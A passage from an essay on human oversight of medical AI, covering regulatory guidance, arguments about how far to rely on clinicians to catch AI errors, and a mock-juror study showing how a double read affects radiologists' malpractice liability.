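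American guidance also emphasises the opportunity to review. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* reports that, under the FDA's guidance, software should give clinicians patient-specific information so that they can review the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgment. A company can meet that expectation by displaying the right information, whether or not clinicians read it or catch errors. The passages quoted in the article don't specify what share of errors clinicians should catch.

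### How far to rely on individual clinicians

Price (2025) argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that regulators leave too much to the clinician who sees the patient. He divides the work of governing medical AI among central bodies such as the FDA, local hospitals, and individual professionals. Central bodies can't foresee every setting, and many hospitals lack the expertise to test AI themselves, so the remaining responsibility falls on individual physicians, who he argues are poorly prepared for it.

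In an interview with Michigan Law, he described two problems. Clinicians who are present often lack the time or training to catch AI errors and are prone to automation bias. In other places, there is no suitable clinician. If a tool that could replace an eye specialist works only when a specialist checks its answers, it doesn't help patients in places without specialists.

In the near term, he wants hospitals to tell clinicians exactly what their role is. Checking a result for accuracy is a different job from explaining it kindly to a patient, and a person may be good at one and have no time for the other. In the longer term, he wants developers to test AI assuming clinicians will provide little oversight, and experts to audit random samples once a product is in use.

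His argument about access is strong. But random audits correct few errors, so his proposal depends on the AI being safe enough by itself. Testing it with minimal oversight therefore matters more than the spot checks. An AI that fails such a test shouldn't be used on the assumption that busy clinicians will correct its errors.

According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that clinicians' review protects patients only when clinicians know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge it, and can intervene in practice. They want hospitals to provide for these conditions from the purchase of a system until its retirement.

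The four conditions help identify obvious failures, such as a reviewer who has ten seconds per case or can't stop a prescription. But meeting them doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. The physicians in Qazi's study had training, time and the freedom to ignore ChatGPT, yet wrong advice still misled them.

The list should also include information about the patient, since Utah's reviewers could approve a dangerous renewal if the AI had not gathered the relevant facts. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* says that clinicians must be able to inspect the underlying clinical information and keep working safely when the AI is unavailable.

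Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, would also involve patients in oversight by telling them what the AI does in their care and letting them question its recommendation or ask for a human review. This could catch some errors that a reviewer can't see, since patients may know, for example, about a hospital stay missing from the record. Yu acknowledges that this will work least well for people who are unconscious, very ill or unfamiliar with digital services.

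Others defend a clinician's approval of each decision more firmly. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, which uses diabetes as its example, argues that clinicians can interpret data, stay aware of the wider situation and draw on experience in ways AI currently can't. It also says that patients often want a physician's oversight before they will trust AI. In an international survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients thought oversight by the endoscopist was necessary. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* argues that only qualified people should be responsible for healthcare.

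The argument from context is the best of these. A physician who knows that a patient is confused about their medicines has information that checking the AI's reasoning would not reveal. The argument supports review by someone who knows the patient much more strongly than review by a remote reviewer who sees only what the AI has collected.

Patients' wishes are a good reason to offer a human decision, but they aren't evidence that the human will catch mistakes. Holding clinicians responsible gives them a reason to be careful, but it is unfair and of little use when they can't see how the software has changed. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

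### How liability affects reviewers

A clinician deciding whether to overrule an AI may also think about being sued. Toro-Tobon and his colleagues describe a specialist who believes a lump in the thyroid is harmless when the AI rates it highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's rating could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but overruling it means writing a justification and risking a lawsuit if the AI turns out to be right.

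*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* tested how the public might judge such a case. Its 282 mock jurors read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist missed the bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and led to permanent brain damage.

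The researchers randomly varied only how the radiologist read the scan. In one version, the radiologist read it once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI's result and again with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. After the single read, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double read, a difference of about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33).

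Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the study measured opinions about one invented case, and real juries hear witnesses and deliberate. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double read would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem. It also reports that jurors sided with the patient about as often after the double read as in scenarios without AI. By that comparison, the double read removed only the extra blame for disagreeing with a correct AI.

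This result gives radiologists who want to protect themselves a reason to record an opinion before they see the AI's, which should also reduce automation bias. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports the researchers' view that the extra reading takes more time but should in theory improve accuracy. The records would also help with measurement, because they show how often the AI led a radiologist to change a right answer to a wrong one. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, told AJMC (2026) that his team had found radiologists making errors when the AI was wrong, in cases they had got right without it.

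However, the legal protection might not depend on the quality of the first read. A radiologist could glance at the scan for a few seconds, record an opinion and then open the AI's result. Review times and planted cases could reveal this habit, but the signed record alone would not.

Radiologists also have an incentive to agree with the AI. Grayson Baird, another of the researchers, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects this to lead to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. In signal detection terms, fear of a lawsuit raises the radiologist's criterion for objecting to the AI, even when their ability to recognise errors stays the same.

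This could do the most damage when the AI wrongly clears a scan. The same team found earlier that mock jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who agreed with the AI than one who disagreed. A radiologist who accepts a false all-clear may therefore face less legal risk than one who rejects a correct alarm, although both have missed the disease. In the breast screening example, an independent opinion matters most for the 80 cancers that the AI missed, but a radiologist would have little legal reason to spend extra time looking for them.

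Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong also reduced the blame in the team's earlier work. Another remedy is to move some liability away from clinicians. HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* reproduces extracts from a Lancet article that proposes shifting responsibility to the organisations that design and deploy these tools. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes making developers responsible for validating updates and hospitals for training and monitoring, while clinicians remain responsible for interpreting an output in light of the patient's condition.

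Making hospitals liable would give them a stronger reason to find out whether their reviewers catch errors. It could also make them reluctant to record the results, since a patient's lawyer could use a measured catch rate of one third as evidence. If the law required hospitals to measure the catch rate, they could no longer choose not to know it.
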